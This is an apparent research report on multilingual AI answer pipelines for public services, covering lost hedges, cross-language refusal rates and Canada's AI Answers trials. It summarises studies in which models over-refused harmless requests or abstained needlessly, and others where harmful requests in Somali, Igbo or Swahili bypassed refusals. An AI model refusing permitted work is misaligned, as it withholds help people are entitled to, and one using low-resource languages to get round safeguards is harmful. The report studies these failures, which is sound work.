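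The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per word as the science sentences, so the models may have had more of them to weaken or remove. Benefits pages are full of "may," "usually" and "in most cases," so they could lose expressions of uncertainty in the same way. Drafting from the original page every time is safest.

Lowering a model's temperature helps preserve facts in translation but seems to make the distortion of doubt worse. In the experiments by Mohamed and colleagues, a low temperature kept facts steadier over repeated translations. When Belem and colleagues set the temperature to zero, certainty distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly because the models raised certainty more often. An operator who lowers the temperature to keep deadlines accurate should also check whether the translations express the same degree of doubt as the source.

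Instructions reduced distortion somewhat. The researchers told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion across the models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in the science paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in the news versions. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced the increases and decreases in certainty. This improves the average, but an individual answer can still lose its "may" or become too cautious.

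Models changed the certainty of statements less often in longer texts than in single sentences. They changed it in only 2% to 5% of sentences when rewriting whole X-ray reports, and in 15% to 25% of claims when rewriting research abstracts. The researchers haven't checked their method for longer texts against human judgements as thoroughly, but these results suggest that the single-sentence rates may overstate how often certainty changes when a model drafts from a full page.

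Nobody has established why models make claims sound more certain. They may have learned the confident style of journalism, or training on human preferences may have rewarded decisive answers. Belem and colleagues tested a third explanation, that models strengthen claims they already treat as true, and found no meaningful connection.

AI-assisted writing may be losing hedges more generally. *SciZoom* (2026) counted words such as "may," "might" and "likely" in the abstracts of machine-learning papers and found that their frequency fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, after language models came into wide use. Assertive words such as "prove" and "show" stayed level. A change in researchers' writing style could have caused some of the drop.

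Belem and colleagues' experiments only involved rewriting English text in English, so the results apply directly to the drafting step, in which a model rewords an English page, but only by analogy to translation. A translator usually follows the original sentence more closely than a paraphraser does, which should protect some hedges. But the translator also has to find an equivalent for each hedge in another language.

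### When readers take the same hedge differently

Even if the draft and the translation both keep the hedge, the user may give it a different weight than an English reader would. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They recruited people fluent in English and one other language, with 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese.

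Each person saw 30 difficult trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. After each question, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", they saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Because each person did this in both languages, differences between groups of people can't explain the result.

French and German made no significant difference to how much people relied on the AI when it expressed weak or moderate confidence. In Japanese, people relied on it more whatever expression it used, including hedges. Japanese speakers routinely hedge, so a Japanese reader may take "I think" as politeness where an English reader takes it as a warning.

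The researchers chose English and Japanese hedges that speakers of each language had rated as similarly weak, moderate or strong, rather than translating the English ones word for word. This makes the result more worrying for translation, because a translator who carefully matched the strength of a hedge could still produce a sentence that people act on more readily than the original.

Rathi and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying two figures:

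overreliance risk = share of confident answers that people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o in English, the risk was 66.3% × 11.3%, or 7.5%. In Japanese it was 78.9% × 14.9%, or 11.7%, partly because GPT-4o made more mistakes when it worked in Japanese. Drafting in English and then translating could avoid those extra mistakes, but not the difference in how people read the answer. If GPT-4o's confident English answers were translated perfectly into Japanese, the risk would be about 78.9% × 11.3%, or 8.9%.

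The same study found that people relied even more on plain answers, such as "The answer is…," than on answers that expressed strong confidence. When a translation drops a hedge such as "may," what remains is usually a plain statement, such as "You are eligible." The statement doesn't emphasize certainty, which may be why people don't think to question it.

Readers can also take a phrase as less certain than the writer intended. When Harris and colleagues gave Chinese students correct translations of the IPCC's phrases, the students' median estimates were 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely", both well below what the IPCC means. Adults in a park in Jinan gave the same medians. British readers often missed the intended meanings too. Only 37% of British students ranked the seven phrases in the order the IPCC intends, compared with 6% of the Chinese students.

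The errors can overstate or understate doubt, so an operator can't fix them with one rule, such as always choosing a stronger hedge. Harris and colleagues favour giving numbers alongside or instead of words. That works for a climate forecast, but a benefits office rarely knows the probability that a particular person will qualify. The office can instead say what the decision depends on. If a translation dropped "may" from "You may qualify, depending on how long you worked and why you left," the reader would still see that the answer is conditional.

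Neither study covers a low-resource language. How Pashto speakers weigh ښایي against the English "may" is unknown.

### What interpreters do with a doctor's doubts

Judging machines against a perfect human translator would be unfair. In *Caution and compliance in medical encounters*, Albl-Mikasa, Glatz and colleagues (2015) studied recordings of interpreters working between German-speaking staff and Turkish- or Albanian-speaking patients in Swiss hospitals. They looked closely at the staff's hedges in four conversations. The table paraphrases some of their examples.

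| What the doctor or nurse said | What the interpreter said |
|---|---|
| The muscles might be causing the pain | The muscles are very probably causing the pain |
| In my view, chemotherapy is partly to blame for the tiredness | Chemotherapy caused the tiredness |
| My suggestion is to do another ultrasound in April | Another ultrasound should take place in April |
| Pain like this can sometimes last a while | Healing takes a long time |

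The changes resemble those in Belem and colleagues' rewrites. A guess became a probability, a partial cause became the whole cause, and a suggestion became close to an instruction. The staff had been cautious because they wanted patients to understand that treatment could fail, to feel able to disagree, and not to blame the hospital later for a promise nobody had made.

The study doesn't give the share of hedges that interpreters lost. Interpreters passed on only 18 of 184 expressions meant to build rapport, such as "wonderful, yes, very good," but that separate count shouldn't be used as an error rate for hedges. The researchers also couldn't read Turkish or Albanian and relied on translations of what the interpreters had said, so some of the doubt may have been lost in those translations. The round trips in *CONFI-Lingual* have the same problem.

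The interpreters' reasons are uncertain because the researchers couldn't interview them. Some may have thought that a hesitant doctor would sound incompetent. They were also working under strain, often alone for more than half an hour and in one case for three hours. Albl-Mikasa and colleagues think the main cause was that the interpreters didn't realise how much the hedges mattered, and they recommend covering this in training and in a short briefing before each appointment.

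A bilingual reviewer of AI answers has an easier task than a medical interpreter, because both texts are on the page and no patient is waiting for the next sentence. But a reviewer who looks mainly for wrong facts could still approve "you are eligible" when the official page is less certain. The operator should explicitly tell reviewers to compare how certain the answer sounds with how certain the official page sounds, since the English draft may already have lost the hedge.

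### What follows for a whole pipeline

The change that matters to the Pashto speaker is the one between the official page and the answer they read. In Belem and colleagues' notation, it has two parts:

total shift = [c(draft) − c(page)] + [c(answer) − c(draft)]

Expressions of doubt can change when an answer is drafted and again when it is translated. The evidence for changes in drafting is fairly good, though it comes from science and radiology, not benefits pages. The evidence for changes in translation is much weaker, because *CONFI-Lingual* measured the combined effect of translating out of English and back. Nobody has measured both kinds of change in one working service.

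The published rates at which drafting and translation raise an answer's certainty should not be combined, because the two studies use different scales and thresholds. The steps also aren't independent, since a translator can't drop a "may" that the draft has already removed. If drafting raised the certainty of 20% of answers and translation raised that of 15%, the share that gained certainty at least once would be 1 − (0.80 × 0.85), or 32%, only if the two steps were independent.

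Translation can also remove doubt from the user's question. If a user writes that they think they were dismissed in March, and the translation states the date as fact, the system may calculate a deadline from a date the user was unsure about. None of these studies tests how doubt changes when the question is translated.

Pipelines therefore probably make some answers sound more certain than their sources, though this has not been proven. How often this happens, and whether it is worse in Pashto than in Spanish, is still unknown.

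An operator can reduce the first part of the shift without waiting for better evidence. Like the version of Jugalbandi for judges, a benefits service could keep the original wording of any sentence that contains a condition or a hedge, and let the model reword the rest. Measuring the second part requires people who read both languages to compare the certainty expressed in the page and in the answer. The same comparison could also serve as an audit test.

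## How refusals and "I don't know" replies change across languages

Sometimes the right reply contains no answer. Suppose the Pashto speaker in the earlier example had resigned three weeks ago and asked whether they could still claim unemployment insurance. The official page doesn't settle whether resigning counts, so a good assistant would say it can't tell. If the translation turns that into "no," the person may give up even though they still have nine of the 30 days left to apply.

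### Three replies that are easy to confuse

A system can refuse because of a rule, abstain because it can't determine the answer, or redirect the user to a person who can help, such as a caseworker. The table gives invented examples of how a faulty translation could change each reply.

| Reply | English draft | What the Pashto might say | What the user might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | I'm not allowed to advise on individual claims. | You are not allowed to make an individual claim. | Give up |
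| Abstention | We cannot tell whether you qualify. | You do not qualify. | Give up |
| Redirection | Ask the benefits office whether you qualify before the 30 days are up. | The benefits office will tell you within 30 days whether you qualify. | Wait for a letter and miss the deadline |

The first two mistakes turn a statement about the assistant into a statement about the user. A small slip can cause either one, because "we cannot tell whether you qualify" already contains a negative and the word "qualify." In all three cases, an English speaker reading the operator's logs would see a suitably cautious draft.

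Researchers have mostly measured how often models decline in each language, but they define declining differently. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, counts a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and gives no substantive information. *PowerBench* (2026) describes a broader rule that also counts vague or off-topic replies. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts "I don't know" as an abstention, along with replies that point out a problem in the question. A garbled reply could be a refusal in one study and not in another, so comparing languages within a study is safer than comparing rates between studies.

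### Harmful requests in English and Somali

The differences can be very large in small models. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four models 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali, with an English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest." The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted all but 34 of the 800 replies. It declined to judge those, so Dahir, a native Somali speaker, labelled them by hand.

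| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |

"Unclear" covers replies that were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language, so the low refusal rates in Somali don't mean that the models usually helped with the harmful requests. Aya, for example, complied with 17 requests in English but only 4 in Somali. Dahir found that nine of the 30 Somali replies that complied were coherent, all of them from Gemma, the model that refused most often in Somali.

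In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found a similar pattern when they required models to answer harmful requests in Igbo or Swahili. They used a language model to sort the replies that caused no harm. For four small models, it classed 17.9% of these replies as real refusals and 79.2% as unusable text or excuses about the language. For four commercial models, it classed 81% as real refusals in Igbo and 91% in Swahili.

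Dahir also gave the small models 50 harmless requests in Somali. Gemma gave helpful replies to 32% of them, and each of the other models to at most 2%. Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Dahir labelled the harmless set by hand and Claude labelled most of the harmful set. Even so, users can't infer from Aya's refusal of a Somali request that the request was dangerous.

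Stronger models can behave much more consistently across languages, at least those with plenty of training text. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful prompts in every tested combination of English, Spanish and Chinese.

### Needless refusals

People asking about a pension or an illness are more likely to get a needless refusal than to need protection from a harmful answer. The evidence is mixed on which languages have more of these refusals.

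Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] tends to…", in both English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, or 3.4%, and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 was reacting to particular English words rather than to the sentences' meaning.

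They describe all 169 refusals as false alarms, but some may have been sensible. A sentence about what a group "tends to" do invites a stereotype, and about 43% of GPT-5.2's English completions contained one. Google Translate also garbled some group names in Swahili, including "Sikh," so GPT-5.2 may not always have recognised which group a sentence was about.

In *HealMed*, GPT-4o, an older model, refused none of 400 medical questions in English, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions across the nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Poor answers were a much bigger problem than refusals. Across the ten models tested for answer quality, half the Swahili replies and 64% of the Zulu ones had problems with medical terms.

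Refusals become more common when a text describes violence or crime, even if the request is routine. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on extracting key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the time in English, 12.5% in French and 25.6% in German. The other three models refused at most 1.4% of the time in any of these languages.

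When the request began by saying that the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court, Llama's refusal rate rose to 69.0% in English, but only to 23.4% in French and 28.5% in German. A team that tested this introduction only in German would have missed most of its effect. A benefits service can receive similar material when someone explains that they left a job after an assault, so it should test such cases.

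*TukaBench* (2026), a safety test for African languages, found that models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts. Refusal rates didn't clearly differ between English and the African languages, but prompts in the African languages got more off-target replies.

Counting refusals also misses answers that merely become less useful. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four large open models with versions of the same models whose refusal behaviour had gone. They used harmless questions that sound risky, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. An LLM judge chose the more helpful answer in each pair. The researchers then calculated

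safety cost = share of pairs in which the judge preferred the version without refusal behaviour

The loss of helpfulness was larger in most of the other languages than in English. Thai and some other languages were exceptions in particular models, and with Qwen3 the small losses seem to reflect safety training that barely worked outside English. On the questions closest to the borderline, refusals explained most of the extra loss. On the other two sets of questions, the models refused at similar rates across languages, but their answers outside English lost more practical detail. Users have no way to notice when an answer leaves out a step, although they can recognise a refusal.

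### Refusals that never say no

Around February 2025, government AI safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the European Union tested how two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, worded refusals in ten languages. Their report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026), states that refusals in most languages gave a reason or suggested a legal alternative, but that the supporting information was weaker in Farsi than in English.

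Refusals also varied in directness. English refusals often began with "I cannot," while Farsi ones tended to begin with an explanation, and many never stated the refusal. When someone asked for help creating malware, one model's English reply called this unethical, while its Farsi reply gave general information about software development and didn't mention malware. Some Cantonese replies told the user "you should not do that" without saying that the model wouldn't help.

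Vij and colleagues suggest that models learned to avoid blunt refusals from cultures that consider them rude, and they name French, Korean and Japanese alongside Farsi. The evidence for French looks weaker, since one of their French examples opens by plainly stating that the model can't give legal advice. The Farsi finding also needs confirmation, because only one person assessed the replies.

An indirect refusal could easily mislead someone with an ordinary question. If a Farsi speaker asked whether they could claim unemployment insurance after resigning and received a polite paragraph about how it works, they might take that as a yes. A translate-retrieve-translate pipeline would probably give a reply closer to the English "I cannot," which might sound abrupt in Farsi but would be harder to mistake for an answer.

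Some Swahili replies contradicted themselves. A model would start explaining something harmful and then decline, or say it wouldn't reveal a secret word and reveal it in the same sentence. A check for the words "I can't" would count such a reply as a successful refusal.

Software has trouble counting refusals. In Farsi, the exercise's LLM judge missed them unless they came at the start of a reply. In one part of the Japanese test, people found 376 refusals among 800 replies, and the judge missed 159 of them, or 42%. It never marked a reply as a refusal when the people hadn't. In Swahili, the judge counted more refusals than people did overall, though it still missed one that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). An operator therefore can't correct the judge's counts with one adjustment for all languages.

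Using several LLM judges doesn't solve this, because judges that share a blind spot would still agree with one another. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement among LLM judges about which replies were refusals, but doesn't compare their verdicts with those of human experts.

### "I don't know" when the answer exists

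Whether a system declines to answer depends on its search results as well as its model. In *MTRACE*, Bakkali and Mudet (2026) built a system that answers French and English questions from Wikipedia passages, without a translation step. They instructed it to say, "I cannot answer this question based solely on the provided information," if the passages don't contain the answer. They tested it on 50 questions they wrote themselves.

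| | System answered | System abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 40 answerable questions | 22 | 18 |
| 10 unanswerable questions | 0 | 10 |

The perfect result on unanswerable questions is less impressive than it looks, because at least one question was absurd: how the Romans' interstellar travels had influenced Egyptian temples. The 18 needless abstentions are more informative. In one, the system declined to answer a French question about the main consequences of the First World War in Europe. Bakkali and Mudet explain that the system retrieved short extracts, which were often too narrow for broad questions.

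Of the 28 abstentions, 18 (64%) were on questions that had an answer. The share would differ in a real service with a different mix of questions, but anyone who took this system's "I cannot answer" as "no" would usually have been wrong. The system's wording is careful because it attributes the failure only to the information provided. A translator that shortened it to "there is no information about this" could lead the Pashto speaker to conclude that no such benefit exists.

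Scoring can reward guessing, as it can in short-answer tests. Bakkali and Mudet's automatic relevance measure gives every abstention a zero, including the ten correct ones. An operator should count correct and needless abstentions separately, as the table does.

Language can also affect how often models needlessly decline to answer. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt warned that a problem might have no solution, the multilingual models spotted unsolvable problems about equally well in all three languages, but they wrongly gave up on solvable ones more often in French and Greek than in English. Without the warning, two Qwen3 models did better in Greek than in English.

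Official advice is very different from maths, but a strict instruction to abstain resembles that warning. If the pattern holds for official advice, a service with such an instruction would lose fewer good answers by drafting in English. It would still need to test this, because a badly translated question can bring up the wrong pages, which can also cause abstentions.

### What going through English probably changes

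In a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline, the model that drafts the answer sees only English, so it should refuse roughly as often as it does for English speakers. This is an inference, and the size of the change depends on the model. If translation were perfect, Llama-3.1-8B would refuse all 100 of Dahir's harmful Somali requests instead of 7, and GPT-5.2 would refuse 169 of the sentences it completed in Swahili. Somali and Swahili speakers would get the same protection and the same needless refusals as English speakers.

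None of these studies tests a complete pipeline, but the experiment by Nawal and colleagues comes close. They separately varied the languages of the request, the web page and the answer. Each harmful request named a page that would help with it, and the model had to decide whether to fetch that page. Ten models agreed to fetch it for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English, and for 67.4% on average in six other languages. Every model's average was higher outside English.

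They also tested eight of the models with harmless requests to summarise a page. The four commercial models fetched the page for about 95% of these requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, they fetched it 39.1% of the time in English and 73.3% in Igbo. The models therefore gave much more protection in English while still serving almost all harmless requests. But a plain request for a summary is an easy case, and in English the models might turn away more harmless questions that mention violence, drugs or suicide.

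Translating only the page made no consistent difference to how harmful the answers were. But when the four commercial models had to write in the page's language instead of English, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4%, mainly because of Chinese and Hindi. A pipeline that drafts in English would probably avoid this increase, while a multilingual model that writes directly in the user's language might not.

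Nawal and colleagues used language models to translate English requests into the other languages. A pipeline instead translates requests into English, and a poor translation might hide what makes a request harmful. It might also make a harmless request look dangerous, as when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite turned a Dinka sentence about soap into an instruction to kill people. A drafting model would probably refuse to answer that, and the person who had asked about soap would not know why.

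The translator may also refuse if it is a language model. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that language models with safety training sometimes declined to translate toxic text. *PowerBench* cites a study that tested five models on translating criminal rulings into English, French, German and Italian. Two refused often, at rates that differed by language. If a pipeline doesn't check for refusals, it could pass "I can't translate this" to the drafting model as though the user had written it.

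The evidence for protection is therefore stronger than the evidence that English brings more needless refusals. GPT-5.2 refused more harmless prompts in English than in Swahili, but GPT-4o refused slightly more medical questions in Swahili and Zulu than in English. Yoon and colleagues also found that safety training usually reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. An operator has to test its own model with harmless questions its users are likely to ask, first in the users' language and then in English translation.

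The operator can do more about the wording of these replies. A service may give thousands of different answers, but it needs only a handful of refusals, abstentions and redirections. A bilingual person could write each one in Pashto once. The system would then send the approved text whenever the English draft was one of these replies, instead of translating the draft. Fixed wording like MTRACE's would make such drafts easy for software to recognise, although a draft that mixed a partial answer with an abstention would still need translation.

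For the person who resigned, the approved Pashto text could say that the assistant can't tell whether they qualify and that this isn't a decision on their claim. It could also give the 30-day deadline and the phone number of an office with a Pashto interpreter.

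## Results from government question-answering services

Canada's federal government has tested a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline on thousands of questions from the public. The service, AI Answers, is on the government's website, Canada.ca, and replies to questions about federal programmes. In its first trial, in summer 2025, experts judged 95% of the English answers and 94% of the French ones accurate. But when people asked in other languages, the experts may have graded the English draft instead of the translation the user saw.

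### One service, two routes

The Canada.ca Experience Office, a team in the federal employment department, built AI Answers with the Canadian Digital Service. When someone asks a question, the system searches federal websites, downloads the relevant pages and has a language model answer from them. The trials used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Answers are about four sentences long and include one link. Users can ask only three questions per conversation, because in longer conversations the model relied more on its training and less on official pages.

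The table shows how the system handles different languages, according to the Canada.ca Experience Office's *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (2026).

| Step | Question in French | Question in another language, such as Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Question the model works from | English translation | English translation |
| Search | Returns French pages | Uses an English query |
| Draft answer | English | English |
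| Answer the user reads | French | Arabic |
| Page the answer links to | French | English |

A French speaker who doubts an answer can open the linked French page and read the rule, but an Arabic speaker may be unable to read that page. Both see the same warning under the answer, "AI can make mistakes, always check your answer."

French speakers have a different problem, because a condition on a French page changes language twice, first when the model drafts the answer in English and again when the system translates the draft into French. For an Arabic speaker, a condition on an English page changes language only once. French speakers are better able to check an answer, but the extra change of language is another point at which a word like "may" can be lost.

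In *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), a talk published by Canada's school for public servants (CSPS), product manager Gil Côté demonstrated the service with an Arabic question about visas. He said the team sends every question, even those in French, through English because AI models handle English much better.

### The three trials

The Canada.ca Experience Office has published results from three trials.

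| | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Answers graded | 800 or about 230 | 994 | 1,155 |
| Accurate, all languages | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Accurate, English | 95% | No figure | 96.9% |
| Accurate, French | 94% | No figure | 96.1% |
| Fully correct and useful | 66% | 80.5% | No figure |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

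The office gives conflicting figures for how many questions experts graded in the first trial. It reports 800, but also 13% of the 1,763 questions, which is about 230. The smaller number seems more likely because the office states that experts graded 30% of all the questions across the three trials, and the overall share is 30% with 230 but 38% with 800. With so few graded answers, the one-point difference between English and French could easily be chance.

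Subject experts from the departments responsible for each topic graded the answers. In the third trial, four partner departments graded at least a quarter of the questions about their own pages. The total for that trial also includes 174 automatic evaluations, in which software scored answers that resembled ones already graded. The office doesn't explain how it chose which answers to grade. If departments picked the questions they found interesting or easy to judge, the accuracy of the remaining answers could be quite different.

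The questions came from real visitors, which makes them better evidence than questions researchers invent. In the first trial, the office invited people on the sign-in page. In the second, it invited randomly selected visitors to 12 pages, and in the third it put banners on 112 pages about subjects such as unemployment insurance and measles. Only about 2% of visitors clicked through on the contact page, and 0.03% to 0.04% did on the health pages.

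The invitations were on English and French pages, so someone who read neither language was unlikely to notice them. Many people who asked in Arabic or another language could probably read some English or French, or were using a browser's translator. The trials may therefore have included few of the people who would depend most on the translated answer.

User feedback became less positive as accuracy rose, perhaps partly because the third trial covered more complex topics. An operator who tracked only thumbs-up ratings would have concluded that the answers were getting worse.

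### What an accuracy score can hide

An answer could count as accurate without being fully correct and useful. In the first trial, 94% of answers were accurate, but only 66% earned the higher grade, which the office calls "golden." In the second trial, the figures were 95% and 80.5%, so about one answer in seven had no outright error but still fell short of golden.

Some of these shortcomings were minor. In the third trial, graders complained most often that the link led to a general topic page instead of the exact page the user needed. A French speaker can reach the right page with a few more clicks, but an Arabic speaker would have to browse in English to find it.

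Other shortcomings, such as leaving out a deadline, could be more serious. The office hasn't published enough detail to show whether its graders would count such an omission as an error. It also hasn't published the share of golden answers for each language, which would show whether French speakers receive less complete advice.

Canada.ca receives about 3,000 comments a day from people trying to use government services. If each comment were instead a question to AI Answers, the third trial's error rate of 3.3% would produce about 100 wrong answers a day. In the first trial, 22% of the people who gave feedback said they no longer needed to phone or visit an office. Skipping the call or visit saves time for both the public and officials when the answer is right, but it also removes one of the few chances to catch a wrong answer.

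### Whether English improved the French answers

The team bases its case for sending French through English on its early tests, in which French answers were more often inaccurate and the model often invented French web addresses. Most pages on Canada.ca have a different address in each language, with "paiements" in one and "payments" in the other, for example. The model tended either to change only the language code in the English address or to make up its own French translation.

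The Canada.ca Experience Office writes that by the second trial its translation method gave French scores almost identical to the English ones, and "much better" than those from processing the question completely in French. It doesn't give a score for French-only processing, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The new method also made two changes at once, giving the model French search results with real addresses and having it draft in English. The search results alone could have fixed many of the invented links. Drafting in English may have improved the answers too, but the team would need to test the changes separately to know. It could have the model draft from the same French pages once in French and once in English, then ask French speakers to grade the final French answers without knowing which language each was drafted in.

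It is also unclear whether French questions were translated into English in the first trial. If they weren't, answering directly in French had already reached 94%, so translation could have added only a little.

The office calls AI Answers' consistency between English and French rare, because French "typically shows 20% higher error rates" in AI applications. It doesn't explain whether this means 20% more errors or 20 percentage points. The first trial's error rates, 5% in English and 6% in French, show exactly the usual gap under the first meaning and a far smaller gap than usual under the second.

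Knowles and colleagues' Canadian study, discussed earlier, gives some independent support for translation, though the benefit depended on the model. The AI Answers team hopes to drop the translation steps as models get better at other languages, and it designed the system so that it can switch models. The comparison would be worth repeating after each switch.

### Which text the experts read

The system's answers matter most to speakers of languages other than English and French, who asked 8.4% of the questions in the first trial. According to the Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025), the system handled 19 of these languages, but less accurately than English and French. The team then began translating these questions into English before searching, and had the system shorten its search queries.

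In the second trial, experts graded 94 answers to questions in 22 other languages. The Canada.ca Experience Office reports that the scores followed a similar pattern to those for English and French, but it gives no separate accuracy figure. An average of about four answers per language is too few to reveal a problem in any one language. For the third trial, the office gives separate figures only for English and French.

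The experts probably read these 94 answers in English. The office keeps English versions in its database "for evaluation and analysis," and departments supplied the graders for their knowledge of programmes. Experts who could also read 22 languages would have been hard to assemble, and the office doesn't mention doing so. It also argues that the similar scores follow "naturally" from answering in English and translating back. That explains why the English drafts should be equally good, but not why the translations should be.

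The evidence is stronger for French. Federal departments work in both official languages, so graders who read French would have been easy to find, and the team reports on the accuracy of the French links as well as the answers. But it hasn't stated that graders read the French text that users received.

If graders read only the English draft, their score covers one part of what the user needs:

share of users who get a correct answer = share of correct drafts × share of those drafts that survive translation

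At Seattle Children's Hospital, translations had harmful errors in 7% of sections in Spanish and 41% in Vietnamese. If 95% of English drafts were correct and translation damaged them at those rates, 88% of Spanish speakers and 56% of Vietnamese speakers would get a correct answer. An expert reading only the English would give both languages the same score. These figures aren't estimates for AI Answers, which uses a different system and handles a different kind of text.

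The formula also assumes that translation did not change the question's meaning before it reached the model. The answers are only a few sentences long, so one qualified reader per language could quickly check both translations by comparing all 94 answers with the original questions and the official pages.

### Where expert graders are essential

Grading by departments also found errors that no translator would find. The employment department found that its own pages gave outdated instructions for submitting forms and lacked information about records of employment. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees public service pay and pensions, found gaps and instructions that weren't in plain language.

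If an answer faithfully repeats an outdated page, a bilingual reviewer who compares it with that page will approve it even though it is wrong. This is good evidence for the builders who want subject experts to check one English version, though for French answers someone has to correct the French page too.

Follow-up questions in the trials were also 2% more likely to produce errors, and the team was still investigating why. When the system needs more information, it asks a clarifying question, but some users in the second trial seemed not to scroll down far enough to see it. Translation adds another risk, because even users who see the question could easily misunderstand it if it is badly translated.

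The Government of Canada expects to launch AI Answers in the fiscal year ending in March 2027, according to its *Guidance for the design of AI help applications on Canada.ca*. The guidance also advises departments that AI Answers should meet their users' needs in most cases, so they needn't build their own assistants. A single service is easier to check and repair, but a weakness in its Arabic or Punjabi would affect answers about every department's programmes.

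### A translation tool for government staff

Canada also has an AI tool, GCtranslate, that helps public servants translate between English and French. The government's Translation Bureau developed it and trained it only on the bureau's own content (Parks Canada, *Discover GCtranslate*, 2026). After a pilot in seven departments and agencies, the government announced a wider rollout in June 2026 (Government of Canada, *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service*, 2026). Federal institutions must adopt it as their default AI translation tool once it is available to them (Government of Canada, *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*).

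In November 2026, the Canadian technology site MobileSyrup reported a large number of errors in the first six months of GCtranslate, the federal government's AI translation tool (*The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes*, 2026). Because GCtranslate is used across the government, a large number of errors could still be a low rate, so the report alone doesn't establish how reliable the tool is. Parks Canada had already warned its staff to expect some mistakes.

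Public servants are in a much better position than AI Answers users to notice GCtranslate's mistakes, because they have the original text and many can read both languages or ask a colleague who can. The risk grows if a department publishes GCtranslate's output without review, because AI Answers could then retrieve a mistake from an official page and repeat it.

### What Jugalbandi's record leaves open

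Canada has at least published scores that outsiders can question. The builders' accounts of Jugalbandi, the Indian welfare assistant, include none. Rathi and Banerjee present it as a business case in *Ecosystem Development for Digital Public Goods* and call it a success. The summary of their case study covers whether to stay open source or become a for-profit company, and whether to add features or expand into new areas, but gives no accuracy figures. It mentions that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, highlighted the project at a company event in 2023, though this isn't evidence that users, such as farmers in Biwan, heard the right deadlines.

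Rathi and Banerjee also discuss Jugalbandi's dependence on outside models. Any accuracy score can become outdated when a supplier updates its model, because the update may improve answers in Hindi and worsen them in another language.

Any Indian government assistant would need a separate score for each language, based on the text or speech that users received. An average across ten languages could look good even if answers in the less-used languages were poor, because Hindi speakers ask most of the questions. The test should also start from users' own voice notes, so it covers speech recognition.

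### Election questions in English and Spanish

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) shows how much a stricter test can reveal. The study, done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, tested six general chatbots on American elections. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims. In June 2026 they put every question to each chatbot in English and in Spanish, with web search switched on, and collected 2,400 answers.

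For the ordinary questions, the researchers first compiled complete answers from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes. Seven analysts then graded the chatbots' replies after a language model had flagged possible problems in them. Where a chatbot's English and Spanish grades differed most, analysts reread a sample of the answers side by side. The analysts judged the Spanish text that a voter would read, whereas AI Answers' graders may not have judged the text that users would read in most languages.

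The definition of an inaccurate answer includes one that "states a conditional outcome as automatic." A benefits answer that changed "you may qualify" to "you are eligible" would count as inaccurate even if every date in it was right.

| Grade on ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Incomplete or unclear | 16% | About 27% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

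Most of the difference came from missing information. Spanish speakers more often got an answer that was basically right but left out a deadline, an exception or some of the accepted identity documents. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so readers could not tell from the length that something was missing. Literal translation also blurred the difference between some terms, such as "polling place" and "county election office".

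The gap between English and Spanish answers was especially wide for one of the simplest questions, whether someone can vote by mail in their state. About 77% of answers were complete in English, compared with 42% in Spanish.

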